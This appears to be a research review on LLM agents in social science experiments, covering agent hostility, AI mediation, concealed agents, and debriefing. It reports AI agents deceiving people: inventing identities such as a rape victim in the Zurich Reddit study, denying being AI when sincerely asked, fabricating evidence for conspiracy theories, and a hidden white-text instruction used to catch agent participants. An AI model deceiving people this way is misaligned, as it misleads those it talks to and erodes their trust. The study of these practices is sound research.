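*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared 248 disputes between people over a jersey with 250 disputes between copies of the same model, for each of four models. The agents received personality profiles that matched the human distribution. On a measure of total anger over the conversation, people scored 0.29, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 about 0.47 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 0.65. Yet agents based on Claude almost never walked away, while those based on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 53% of disputes. A researcher who monitors only anger in the text could therefore miss a breakdown of talks, and one who monitors only breakdowns could miss anger.

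The agents also varied less than people did. This makes them attractive as confederates, since every participant gets a similar opponent, but poor substitutes for participants in a pilot, because the most volatile person in a real sample may behave unlike any of the agents. Personality instructions do not solve this problem. Kwon and colleagues (2026) found that neuroticism was the strongest predictor of how people behaved in these disputes, whereas extraversion and agreeableness had stronger effects on models. An agent told to be "very agreeable" may therefore not argue as an agreeable person would.

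An older set of simulations provides evidence against the simple model. In *I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2024), one agent played a prison guard and another played a prisoner who wanted either more time in the yard or to escape. The setup imitated the 1971 Stanford prison experiment, in which students playing guards abused students playing prisoners. Five models produced 2,000 conversations of 19 messages each, but the analysis excluded two of the models because they failed to stay in role too often.

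The guard's instructions had the largest effect on the share of toxic messages. Telling the guard to be abusive raised that share by about 25 percentage points compared with leaving its personality blank, and telling it to be respectful lowered it by about 12. A rebellious prisoner added about 10 points. Assigning the roles was enough to produce some abuse, even when neither agent had a personality. A peaceful prisoner raised the guard's own share of toxic messages by about 7 points.

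Hostility seldom grew over the conversation. It usually stayed level, or peaked early and then declined. Campedelli and colleagues also tested whether one agent's toxicity predicted the other's next message, and found a significant link in at most 25% of the conversations in any scenario. They conclude that the agents were not reacting to each other predictably. With no more than ten messages per side, the test can easily miss a real effect, but the result still shows that an agent can be hostile without the conflict escalating.

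The model can accommodate this with a constant, c, for the hostility that the system prompt puts into every message regardless of what the participant writes:

aₜ₊₁ = c + f × g × aₜ

If the agent ignores the other side's tone, g is 0 and hostility stays at c, much as it did with many of the guards. If the product of f and g is between 0 and 1, hostility rises at first and then levels off at c / (1 − f × g). A prompt can therefore cause harm by making the agent either hostile from the start or too responsive to hostility.

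Hostile conversations also lasted longer in simulated debates from 2026. In *Beyond Inefficiency*, pairs of agents argued until one convinced the other, and in some debates one agent was abusive. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS, debates averaged 7.7 turns when both agents were civil and 13.4 under heavy toxicity. With Mistral's smaller model, the average rose from 8.3 to 20.1. If people behaved similarly, participants in an experiment's hostile condition would receive more messages in addition to harsher ones.

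The abusive agent also won significantly more often than its civil opponent. *Beyond Inefficiency* treats this as a persuasive advantage, but the agent may instead have won more often because language models tend to agree with whoever they are talking to. In the diet debates, people changed their minds far less often than agents did, so the finding may not apply to people.

Even a mention of hostility in an agent's instructions can lead it to produce toxic speech unprovoked. *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* (2025) describes simulated online discussions in which some agents played trolls and the others had instructions to respond to toxic speech. The trolls were reliably toxic, but the other agents also produced toxic speech in discussions without trolls.

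Models often choose escalation in crisis games, in which players make decisions for countries close to war. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), eight agents represented different nations. All five of the models tested escalated at the start, and none showed significant de-escalation later. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that these agents chose from 27 predefined actions over a simulated 14-day crisis. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with teams simulated by models. The simulated teams behaved much the same whether the prompt described their members as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

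These games provide almost no evidence about the welfare of participants. The experts and the models played separately, so no expert had to read an agent's threats, and deciding to attack a fictional country is not comparable to insulting a participant. The pacifist result still suggests that a single word in a prompt may not keep an agent peaceful.

### When agents calm a conflict

Several experiments with people show agents improving conversations. The Decoder reports that the AI's suggested rewordings in the gun-control study by Argyle and colleagues (2023) made conversations less divisive and improved their quality without changing views on policy. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) summarizes a study by Tessler and colleagues (2024) in which AI-facilitated discussions helped people engage with opposing views and find more common ground.

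Hale and Gratch tested whether an agent could do this during a dispute. Their mediator used two OpenAI models. GPT-5 mini read each new message and rated from 1 to 10 how much the dispute needed an intervention. If the score was above 7, the larger GPT-5 wrote one. The instructions were to stay neutral and seek a voluntary agreement, and they listed reasons to intervene, including personal attacks and deadlock. Other disputes had either no mediator or a human mediator, who came from the same recruitment website and read the same list.

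After the AI mediator's messages, the average score for negative emotion in the seller's text fell from 0.24 to 0.18. The score did not fall significantly with human mediators, or in unmediated disputes at the points where GPT-5 mini would have called for an intervention. The comparison with unmediated disputes is important because a mediator steps in when tempers are high, and they might have cooled anyway.

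Disputes ended in a walkaway 47% of the time with the AI mediator, 58% with a human one and 54% with none, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The human mediators were also untrained. Another language model produced the emotion scores. Its ratings of anger correlated with people's ratings at 0.58, but its ratings of fear and sadness barely correlated with theirs. The AI mediator probably made sellers' language less angry, but it is less clear whether the sellers felt better.

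An agent can disagree with someone and still calm the conversation. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, had people chat with a bot that argued against their position on a divisive issue, such as gun regulation. According to the Social Science Research Council, the two experiments included 1,035 US adults. One version of the bot argued firmly and directly, while the other also accepted that people could hold different views and asked questions. People who heard counterarguments ended up with less extreme views than those who chatted about something nonpolitical. Those who talked to the accepting, curious version also felt warmer toward people who disagreed with them and were more willing to talk to them again.

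The Decoder's *Respect instead of sarcasm* describes an earlier experiment at the University of Copenhagen in which 3,303 people in the United States and Britain responded to political arguments written by GPT-4. The researchers varied the style and tone of the arguments and found that targeted changes could make the exchanges significantly more constructive.

The same technology can thus escalate a conflict or calm it, sometimes within a single chat. Which it does seems to depend mostly on the agent's task. Hale and Gratch's customer was trying to win a dispute, while their mediator had no stake in it and was trying to reach an agreement. The mediator also made concrete proposals, such as a partial refund in exchange for softer reviews. It suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators, who tended to say only that both sides would have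 to compromise. Hale and Gratch think these proposals may explain why sellers did better with the AI mediator when the two sides cared about different things, but they did not test this directly.

Whether people agreed to the conversation may also matter. Hruschka and Appel's participants had signed up to chat, whereas the users in the X experiment were criticized in public by a stranger. Letting senders control the final wording, as the gun-control study did, may also help. No single experiment varied all these conditions, so their relative importance is uncertain.

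Some of the more optimistic work has not yet included real disputants. In *From Moderation to Mediation*, Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) had models judge heated arguments from Reddit and write messages to defuse them. They scored the messages against principles, compared them with human ones, and used simulated users to estimate their effect. A simulated user may accept a gentle message that a furious person would resent, especially given how readily agents gave way in the diet debates.

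### Setting a dose of hostility and holding it

Researchers who study conflict can't make every agent polite. Hale and Gratch gave the customer's role to GPT-4o because many people who play that role never get angry, and a mediator has little to do in a calm dispute. The hostile condition has to be strong enough to matter and mild enough to be acceptable for every participant.

Escalation depends partly on the topic and the setting. Flamino and colleagues chose diets because the subject touches on many issues without dividing people as deeply as politics does. The jersey dispute is role-play, so any insult is aimed at a fictional seller, and the university's ethics board classified Hale and Gratch's study as minimal risk. Role-play offers only partial protection, though. In one KODIS dispute between two people, the seller called the customer "a liar and a thief" over a fictional jersey.

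A condition's label does not reliably show how strong the condition is. In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Mistral's debates lasted 15.1 turns under "mild" toxicity and 13.1 under "moderate" toxicity. In *The High Cost of Incivility* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 refused so often under "heavy" toxicity that there were too few debates to analyze. A content filter can also weaken a hostile condition by blocking hostile messages. Researchers therefore need to rate what the agent actually writes in a pilot and use those ratings to define the level of hostility. For the jersey dispute, a limit might be three dismissive messages per participant, all about the product listing rather than the seller's character.

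Holding the dose steady is harder if the agent responds to the participant's tone. Suppose the prompt adds 0.5 units of hostility to every message and the human factor is 1.1. If the agent ignores the participant's tone, its hostility stays at 0.5. With an agent factor of 0.5, it levels off at about 1.1. With a factor of 0.8, it climbs to about 4.2, more than eight times the intended dose. This climb is slow, reaching about 2.0 by the agent's fifth message and 3.8 by its twentieth, so pilot conversations need to be as long as the real ones.

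The most reliable solution is to write the provocations in advance, send them at fixed points, and have the agent stay neutral the rest of the time. Every participant then receives the same hostile messages, but researchers can't use this design to study how two sides provoke each other.

For hostility to fall, the agent has to react to the participant's tone, and its instructions need to make it return less hostility than it receives. If a participant returns 1.1 times the hostility they receive (a human factor of 1.1), an agent that matched them exactly would let hostility grow by 10% each round, even if the prompt added none of its own. The agent factor would have to stay below about 0.91, or below 0.71 for a participant with a human factor of 1.4. Researchers don't know in advance which participants have high factors, so the study also needs a stop rule for any session in which hostility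 passes the agreed limit.

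## Concealed agents and informed consent

Participants who know they are talking to an agent can discount what it writes, keep details private, or leave. Researchers sometimes don't tell participants about the agent because people behave differently when they know. In the economic games of Dvorak and colleagues, for instance, people trusted the other player less when they knew ChatGPT was making the decision.

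Concealment denies participants the choice to refuse contact with an AI. Some people do not want to talk to one, and others would mind a technology company's servers processing what they write. Concealment also misleads participants about whom they are confiding in. Someone who describes a divorce to a sympathetic stranger is probably hoping for another person's understanding, and may feel humiliated to learn that the stranger was an AI.

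Researchers can also hide an agent's purpose while disclosing that it is an AI. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults chatted for a month with "Day", which they knew was a chatbot, but they did not know that it had a goal for each conversation. When the researchers revealed the goals and the profiles Day had built of the participants, some felt empowered and others became disenchanted.

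### The University of Zurich experiment

The best-known case of concealment took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich answered posts with AI-written comments from accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary users. They did not tell the posters, the forum's volunteer moderators or Reddit.

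The researchers have remained anonymous, but their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure. They first excluded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions:

- In the generic condition, the models saw only the post's title and text.
- In the personalization condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
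- In the community-aligned condition, a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote in the forum's usual style.

For each post, the software generated 16 candidate replies. Another model compared them in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the winner for harmful content. The reply then appeared on the forum after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

Choosing one reply from 16 can make a rare behavior common. If a model invents a personal history in one reply out of ten, and the replies are independent, at least one of the 16 will contain such a history 81% of the time. A judge that favors personal stories will tend to pick that reply. A pilot study that examined single replies would therefore badly underestimate how often participants read an invented history.

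Posters awarded deltas to 18% of the personalized comments, 17% of the generic ones and 9% of the community-aligned ones, compared with 3% of ordinary human comments. The human comments were unselected, while the agents posted the best of 16 attempts. The researchers also dropped posts that were later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061. The gap between personalized and generic comments was well within the margin of error, so profiling people, the most intrusive part of the design, had no detectable benefit.

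According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers' profiling prompt also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent and donated their data. The users did not know they were being profiled.

The forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) described some of the invented identities in *META*, a post to their users. The agents had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor specializing in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. In one comment, an agent accused members of a religious group of causing hundreds of deaths.

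### Disclosure and its consequences

The university's ethics committee had seen the plan in April 2024. Swissinfo reported that it was one of four proposed tests and the only one with AI bots. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging". It had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding. The moderators say that the researchers later switched from the values-based arguments the committee had considered to personalized ones, without consulting it again.

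The researchers contacted the moderators on March 17, 2025, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026). The moderators complained to the university, waited for its answer, and told the forum's users on April 26. They asked the university to advise against publication, apologize publicly, review how the study had been approved, and require researchers to get permission from moderators in future.

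They got only part of this. The chair of the ethics committee told them that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, and that the committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with communities beforehand. But the university also wrote that suppressing publication would be disproportionate, because the project had yielded important insights and its risks, including trauma, were minimal. Reddit banned the accounts. Its top lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university promised a detailed investigation.

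Reports differ on the size of the experiment. heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* gives a total of 13 accounts, but the moderators listed only the 13 that were still active and said Reddit had already removed others. Jaidka and Ahmed mention both 34 and 33 accounts, and the data they analyzed contain 33 accounts and 1,532 comments. The Decoder reports 1,783 comments. The experiment therefore probably used 33 or 34 accounts, but the number of comments is less certain.

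Jaidka and Ahmed also say both that the experiment was halted after a backlash and that it had finished before the researchers contacted the moderators. The draft calls it "still ongoing", but the researchers' message to the moderators described the commenting in the past tense. The experiment had most likely ended by the time of the public outcry in late April, which stopped only the publication.

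### How often the agents claimed an identity

Reddit allowed the moderators to release the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label all 1,532. The model labeled 46.1% as targeting an identity, which means referring to characteristics such as race, religion, age or politics. It labeled 42.9% as adopting an identity, which means claiming one in the first person. About 22% received both labels, and 67.2% received at least one.

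The 67.2% figure overstates the deception, because a comment could count as targeting just for mentioning "teenagers" or "American tourists", which deceives nobody. The 657 comments that adopted an identity are a better measure. Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors, so the true number is probably similar. A separate label, for appeals to first-hand experience, applied to 64.7% of comments, although an agent has no such experience. Nobody can tell whether profiling made false identities more common, because the released data do not link comments to conditions.

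A researcher read each comment before it appeared, but such a review prevents only what the reviewer considers harmful. The Zurich researchers evidently saw no harm in a comment that falsely claimed to be from a trauma counselor.

### The researchers' defense and the replies to it

In a message quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers apologized to the moderators for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. They argued that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rule, that people on the forum ask for arguments against their views, and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. They later added that none of the comments advocated harmful positions, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. According to BGR's *Researchers Ran An Unauthorized AI Experiment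 On Redditors*, they considered the study low-risk and believed it could help communities defend themselves against malicious campaigns.

The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's data, without experimenting on anyone who had not consented. This only partly answers the researchers, because an offline test cannot show whether a real poster changes their mind during a live discussion. The draft also points out that many earlier experiments used paid participants who knew that researchers were observing them. The Zurich researchers had identified a real gap in the evidence, but that did not entitle them to fill it without asking the forum's users for consent.

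The moderators would have declined this study, but they list others the forum has taken part in and say they are happy to help researchers who approach them first. Posters do ask for counterarguments, but they expect people to write them. Someone persuaded by an agent's made-up testimony as a survivor has been given false evidence, and may keep believing it unless somebody corrects it.

Critics also saw harm to the forum itself. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose without that trust. A reviewer who reads one comment at a time would miss this harm, because it comes from users learning that any comment might be fake. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the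 worst violations of research ethics she had seen.

### Concealment with more safeguards

Ethics boards sometimes approve deception, and participants can agree to a study without knowing everything about it. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied scams in which criminals befriend people online before stealing from them. They told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to text two partners for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. One partner was a trained member of university staff and the other was an agent. Both followed a plan based on scammers' methods for building trust, but kept the conversations platonic.

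The ethics board gave four reasons for approving the concealment:

1. The risks were no greater than in everyday online messaging, where people cannot be certain who their partner is.
2. Telling participants beforehand would have defeated the scientific purpose.
3. No version without deception was feasible.
4. Participants would receive an immediate, scripted debriefing and could have their data deleted.

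The second and third reasons concern the value of the research rather than the welfare of participants. They also don't seem to account for Bail's proposed compromise of warning everyone that they may encounter an AI. Such a warning might have made participants more suspicious, but it would have left them some choice. The first reason is also open to doubt, because few everyday contacts follow a week-long plan taken from scammers.

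The practical safeguards were much stronger than in Zurich. The researchers screened people for severe distress before the study and banned links, media and contact outside the chat. Software scanned for worrying keywords, a staff member reviewed the messages twice a day, and the protocol included stop rules and referrals to counseling.

Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished, and none of the withdrawals was related to harm. Gressel and colleagues report no adverse events, but with so few people the true rate could still be as high as 9%. Participants trusted the agent more than the human partner, and 46% installed a harmless app at the agent's request, compared with 18% at the human's.

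One participant who had enjoyed the agent's company asked whether it was using AI. The agent replied that it was typing between work projects, and the participant believed it. After the debriefing, the participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." This reaction may not count as an adverse event, but it shows that a debriefing can upset the person who receives it. The agent had also given a false answer to a sincere question, which goes further than not disclosing what it was.

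*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots on Reddit* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder deception. From April 2025 to January 2026, automated accounts gave Reddit users awards worth one dollar for their posts and comments. Some accounts appeared human, while others introduced themselves as bots. A short message either praised the recipient's logic, empathy or integrity, or explained that the award came from a lottery. The experiment covered 2,442 posts and comments, including a control group that received nothing.

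The researchers had ethics approval but did not ask for consent. They assigned the awards at random and deceived recipients about the reasons for them, as well as about the "human" accounts. They limited the risk by choosing general-interest forums and screening out sensitive posts. They considered having GPT-4 write a public comment with each award, but dropped the idea because its comments were generic and might have annoyed people. Recipients therefore saw only fixed messages of at most 100 characters, and the researchers could check every possible message in advance.

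Recipients were more likely to write back to an apparent human than to a labeled bot, which supports the scientific case for concealment. The awards had little other effect, except that lottery awards from bots seem to have made people post less. Oda and colleagues concluded that collecting more data would be ethically problematic because the awards did not appear to benefit anyone. They decided that debriefing recipients individually was not viable and planned a public post on Reddit when the study was published. Many recipients will probably never see it, although they were misled much less seriously than someone who believed a false story about rape.

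### Guidelines from 2016

Researchers had discussed these problems before language models could hold a convincing conversation. In *Bots as Virtual Confederates*, Krafft, Macy and Pentland (2016) proposed three guidelines for using bots in online experiments where consent is hard to obtain. First, bots should behave ordinarily and expose people only to things they would encounter anyway. Researchers should use them only in communities that already have bots, and the bots' actions and attributes should not be unusual. Second, researchers should reduce harm, including by filtering offensive content, avoiding explicit deception and, for sensitive topics, having a person supervise. Third, they should carefully evaluate the benefits and drawbacks in the particular community, with advice from people who know it.

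| Guideline | Zurich experiment | Seven-day study | Reddit awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots already present | Common on Reddit, but the forum banned undisclosed AI | Private chats created for the study | Common on Reddit |
| Ordinary actions and attributes | Comments looked ordinary, but with invented identities | Daily contact based on scammers' methods | Small awards with short messages |
| Harm reduction | A researcher read each comment but allowed false identities | Distress screening, alerts, daily review and stop rules | Fixed messages and no sensitive topics |
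| Careful evaluation | Moderators not consulted, committee's advice not followed | Ethics board approved the deception | Ethics approval and a pilot |

The Zurich experiment clearly fails the third guideline, which warns against explicit deception. The first, which requires bots to blend in, is harder to apply because the comments seemed ordinary. According to the draft, users never suggested that AI had written them. In 2016, ordinary behavior was a reasonable sign of low risk, since a bot that upvoted a few posts or repeated stock phrases could do little damage. But an agent built on a language model can invent a traumatic past and still be indistinguishable from other users. Since some human users also lie about themselves, even an invented past might count as ordinary. The third guideline therefore now protects people better than the first.

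The seven-day study fits the guidelines less well because its participants had agreed to take part in research. Krafft and colleagues recommend looking for designs that allow consent, and this study's design partly did. The awards study comes closest to what they had in mind, although its "human" accounts and insincere praise were still explicit deception.

Krafft and colleagues also advise researchers to follow a site's terms of service. They allow exceptions only if the research question cannot be answered otherwise, the benefits outweigh the risks, and the ethics board approves the violation. The Zurich researchers could argue that they met the first condition, but their ethics committee had told them to obey the rules.

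### Disclosure duties in December 2026

Ethics board approval does not exempt a study from the law or from a contract with the company that supplies the model. Jaidka and Ahmed cite OpenAI's usage policies of January 2025, which restricted false online engagement and required disclosure to people interacting with an automated system. The Zurich experiment, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, was still running then. Providers often revise such policies, so researchers should save the version in force when the study runs. If the protocol involves concealment, they should also ask the provider for written permission.

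Article 5 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior and impair their ability to make informed decisions, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Few approved experiments should come near that threshold. Article 50, which applies from August 2, 2026, is more relevant. It requires providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly are told they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

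The Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. This exemption might cover an agent built for a single experiment, but it is less clear whether it covers a commercial product that researchers adapt or an agent they release on a public forum. Researchers would need legal advice before relying on the exemption, and it does not remove the ethical need for consent.

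Researchers cannot rely on a model to disclose that it is an AI. Gressel and colleagues asked agents posing as people direct questions such as "Are you a bot?" The agents used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and none disclosed that it was an AI in 300 attempts. Newer models may behave differently, but if a protocol promises participants an honest answer to this question, researchers should test whether the agent gives one.

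Jaidka and Ahmed argue that disclosure alone is not enough and that independent auditors should examine how agents make themselves credible. A labeled agent could still cite a false source or claim to have worked in a hospital.

### Uninvited agents

Participants can also conceal agents from researchers. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes participants who use a language model for part of a task, such as translation or wording, from those who have it complete the whole study. Agents that control a web browser can already read instructions, click through consent forms and complete questionnaires with little or no human help. The researcher then has a record of consent from someone who may never have read the form.

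In one of the researchers' pilots, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Some answers were obviously machine-written, though copying or pasting does not prove that a participant used AI. In the main study, the researchers blocked pasting and added several checks, including an instruction in white text that people could not see but software could read. Sixteen participants (1.6%) gave the answer specified in that instruction. Only two of the 16 had low scores on a separate test for bots, so that test alone would have missed most of them. A few participants passed every check but gave identical, nonsensical answers.

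In *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*, Anders, Buder and colleagues (2026) raise the further possibility that criminals could build agents to impersonate participants in large numbers and collect the payments. They call this speculative, although other researchers have shown that it could work in principle.

In a survey that people complete alone, an uninvited agent spoils the data. In a group study, it also talks to the other participants. If a share s of those who join are agents, assigned to groups at random, the chance that a person in a group of k meets at least one is

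1 − (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹

If 2% of participants are agents, a person in a group of six has about a 10% chance of sharing it with at least one agent. If 5% are agents, the chance is about 23%. The real share of agents in group studies is unknown because most measurements come from surveys and writing tasks. Live chat may deter some people from delegating to an agent, but agents can already hold a fluent conversation.

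Researchers have not written or tested an uninvited agent's prompt, and the study's software does not record it. The agent may insult someone, invent a bereavement or give dangerous advice, and the other participants will blame a person. Researchers can pause an agent that the study platform runs, but they must notice an uninvited one before they can remove its account. If nobody notices it, researchers will not mention it in the debriefing, and participants will still believe that they spoke with a person.

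Defenses include puzzles that are easier for people than for models, limits on repeated entries, identity checks, and live video sessions. Each has drawbacks. Blocking copy and paste can hinder people who use assistive technology, and recording faces or mouse movements intrudes on privacy. Repeated warnings about AI can also make participants suspicious of one another. Rilla and colleagues point out that people who expect a machine partner may change how much they cooperate, trust or disclose, even when everyone in the group is human.

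Concealed experiments can add to that suspicion once they become public. Krafft and colleagues explain that economists have long generally forbidden deception for a similar reason. Participants who expect to be tricked may behave differently in honest studies too. To keep participants' trust, researchers running an online group study could state in the consent form whether they may have added agents, and admit that they cannot guarantee that everyone else is human.

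## False beliefs planted during a study and what debriefing repairs

Participants who know they are talking to an AI can still leave a study believing something false that it told them. Sometimes this is an accident, as when an agent facilitating a discussion invents a statistic. In other studies, researchers instruct the agent to argue for a false claim to measure how persuasive it is, then rely on the debriefing to correct the belief.

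False beliefs may be harder to correct when they come from a tailored dialogue than from a fixed text. When everyone reads the same false article, one written correction can cover all of it. An agent gives each participant different evidence and answers their doubts, so nobody can write the full correction in advance. Participants may also think of their own reasons to support the false belief, which the correction would miss.

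Conversation can also plant more false beliefs. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) reports that people who spent 10 to 20 minutes with a generative chatbot formed about three times as many false memories as a control group. A survey and a chatbot with a fixed script both produced fewer than the generative chatbot. This comparison does not measure how hard the false memories are to remove.

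### Experiments with conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 US adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. They then chatted with a model instructed to argue either for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned that information in the study might not be accurate.

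In every study but the third, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence. The table covers the conversations in which the model was instructed to argue for the theory.

| Study | Model | Change in belief (points) | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,092 people) | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| 2 (814 people) | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| 3 (818 people) | Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | 5.9% |
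| 4 (1,272 people across four models) | Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| 4 | Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| 4 | GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

When the model argued against the theory, belief fell by 12.1, 12.9 and 11.0 points in the first three studies. Without the instruction to be truthful, GPT-4o was therefore about as good at spreading a dubious belief as at reducing one, and its standard safeguards made little difference. None of the four studies had a control group that chatted about another topic, but in earlier experiments with the same method, including *Just the Facts* (2026), people in such groups barely changed their beliefs.

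The instruction to be truthful cut the increase in belief by about two-thirds. One reason is that the model failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of conversations, and often argued against it instead. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was less persuasive than without the instruction. But an agent can mislead people without writing anything false, for example by leaving out context. In the most accurate quarter of these conversations, belief in the theory still rose by about five points.

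GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions. All four models in the last study now have successors, so researchers can't assume that a current model will refuse in the same way, or that it will comply.

Everyone whose agent had been told to argue for the theory then went through a two-step debriefing. First, they read that the AI may have used false information and confirmed that they had probably seen false claims. Then they chatted with a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the whole transcript, the first agent's system prompt, and instructions to rebut each false claim, so the correction was as specific as the original arguments.

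Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first study, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second study it fell by 15.4 points, ending 3.2 points below the start. One participant's belief that the government uses chemtrails to control behavior rose from 49 to 99 during the first conversation, then fell to 10 after the correction.

These effects are large, but participants gave their last rating in the same session, right after the correction, and Costello and colleagues report no follow-up. Participants had also just confirmed that they had seen false claims, which may have made a high rating feel embarrassing. The average fell below its starting point, but some participants may still have ended above theirs. The second agent's task was to rebut false claims, so it may have left true but misleading ones unanswered.

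The first conversation also raised belief in conspiracy theories that the agent had not discussed. Costello and colleagues measured this effect before the debriefing but not after, so it is unclear whether the correction also reduced those beliefs.

### Hidden incentives and deceptive explanations

An agent can also shift beliefs while appearing only to give advice. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. In four of the six conditions, the agent had a hidden incentive that was either harmful or beneficial to the user. For example, the harmful version of the investing agent promoted the belief that investing more money is generally good, even in high-risk investments.

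Participants rated their belief and their confidence in it from 0 to 100, before and after 5 to 10 exchanges with an agent. Belief ratings moved by an average of 15.8 points, up or down. This average overstates the effect of manipulation because it includes people whose agent had no hidden incentive, as well as the ordinary variation when people answer twice. The odds of a shift toward the harmful belief are a better measure, and harmful incentives doubled them.

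Shen and colleagues limited the risk by excluding extreme topics such as self-harm, illegal activity and severe coercion. An ethics board approved the deception, and the consent form stated that participants would learn some details only at the end. The debriefing revealed the incentive and the purpose of the research. Participants rated whether the incentive was morally wrong, but they did not rate their original belief again, and nobody contacted them later. Someone who had become keener on risky investments may have left the study still holding that view.

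Researchers could not have identified the participants who needed more help by scanning the transcripts. Shen and colleagues tried several automated methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion, and even the best one had a correlation of only 0.14 with the size of the belief change. Researchers therefore have to ask participants whether they still hold a false belief.

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an older experiment with a much weaker debriefing. Its 1,192 participants each saw 20 news headlines or trivia statements with feedback written by GPT-3, about half of it deceptive. Feedback that called a false headline true raised belief in it by 0.71 points on a five-point scale, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32.

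At the end of the study, participants learned that some of the feedback "was simply deceptive", but they were left to guess which half of their 20 answers to distrust. Danry and colleagues had checked every explanation in advance, so they could have given participants a list of the correct answers. That would be impossible with an agent that makes up its arguments during the conversation, unless a person or program reviews each transcript afterward.

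### Whether debriefing restores the original belief

A standard debriefing often fails to undo the effects of misinformation shown during a study. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) repeated two well-known misinformation experiments with 1,827 people. False content about COVID-19 raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points compared with harmless content. Among people who received a standard debriefing before they answered, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher. That 5.9-point reduction could have been due to chance.

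Standard debriefings worked better for myths that few people care about, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in each hemisphere. For political claims, Clayton and colleagues designed a stronger version. Participants read a detailed fact-check immediately after the measurements, then had to affirm that they had seen false information. In two experiments with 4,772 people, this version improved accuracy by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while a standard debriefing had no discernible effect. Costello and colleagues' procedure has the same two steps but replaces the fixed fact-check with a conversation. Clayton and colleagues did not test whether people sincerely changed their minds or for how long.

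Most of the evidence on lasting effects comes from studies that did not use agents. In *Debriefing works* (Greene and Murphy, 2023), 1,547 people returned a week after reading invented news about COVID-19 and receiving a correction for each story. They rated the stories they had already seen at 18.9 out of 100 for truthfulness, compared with 22.1 for invented stories that were new to them. On average, the corrections therefore seem to have lasted a week. But 22% of participants still believed the most convincing story, about a contact-tracing app, after another debriefing.

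People can keep believing false information after it has been corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a classic demonstration, people read a fictional newspaper account that blames a fire on arson, and many still believe this after a correction. A related idea, the sleeper effect, is that people forget the correction sooner than the claim, so belief can return after a delay. Greene and Murphy looked for this effect in people's plans for their health and found no sign of it after one week.

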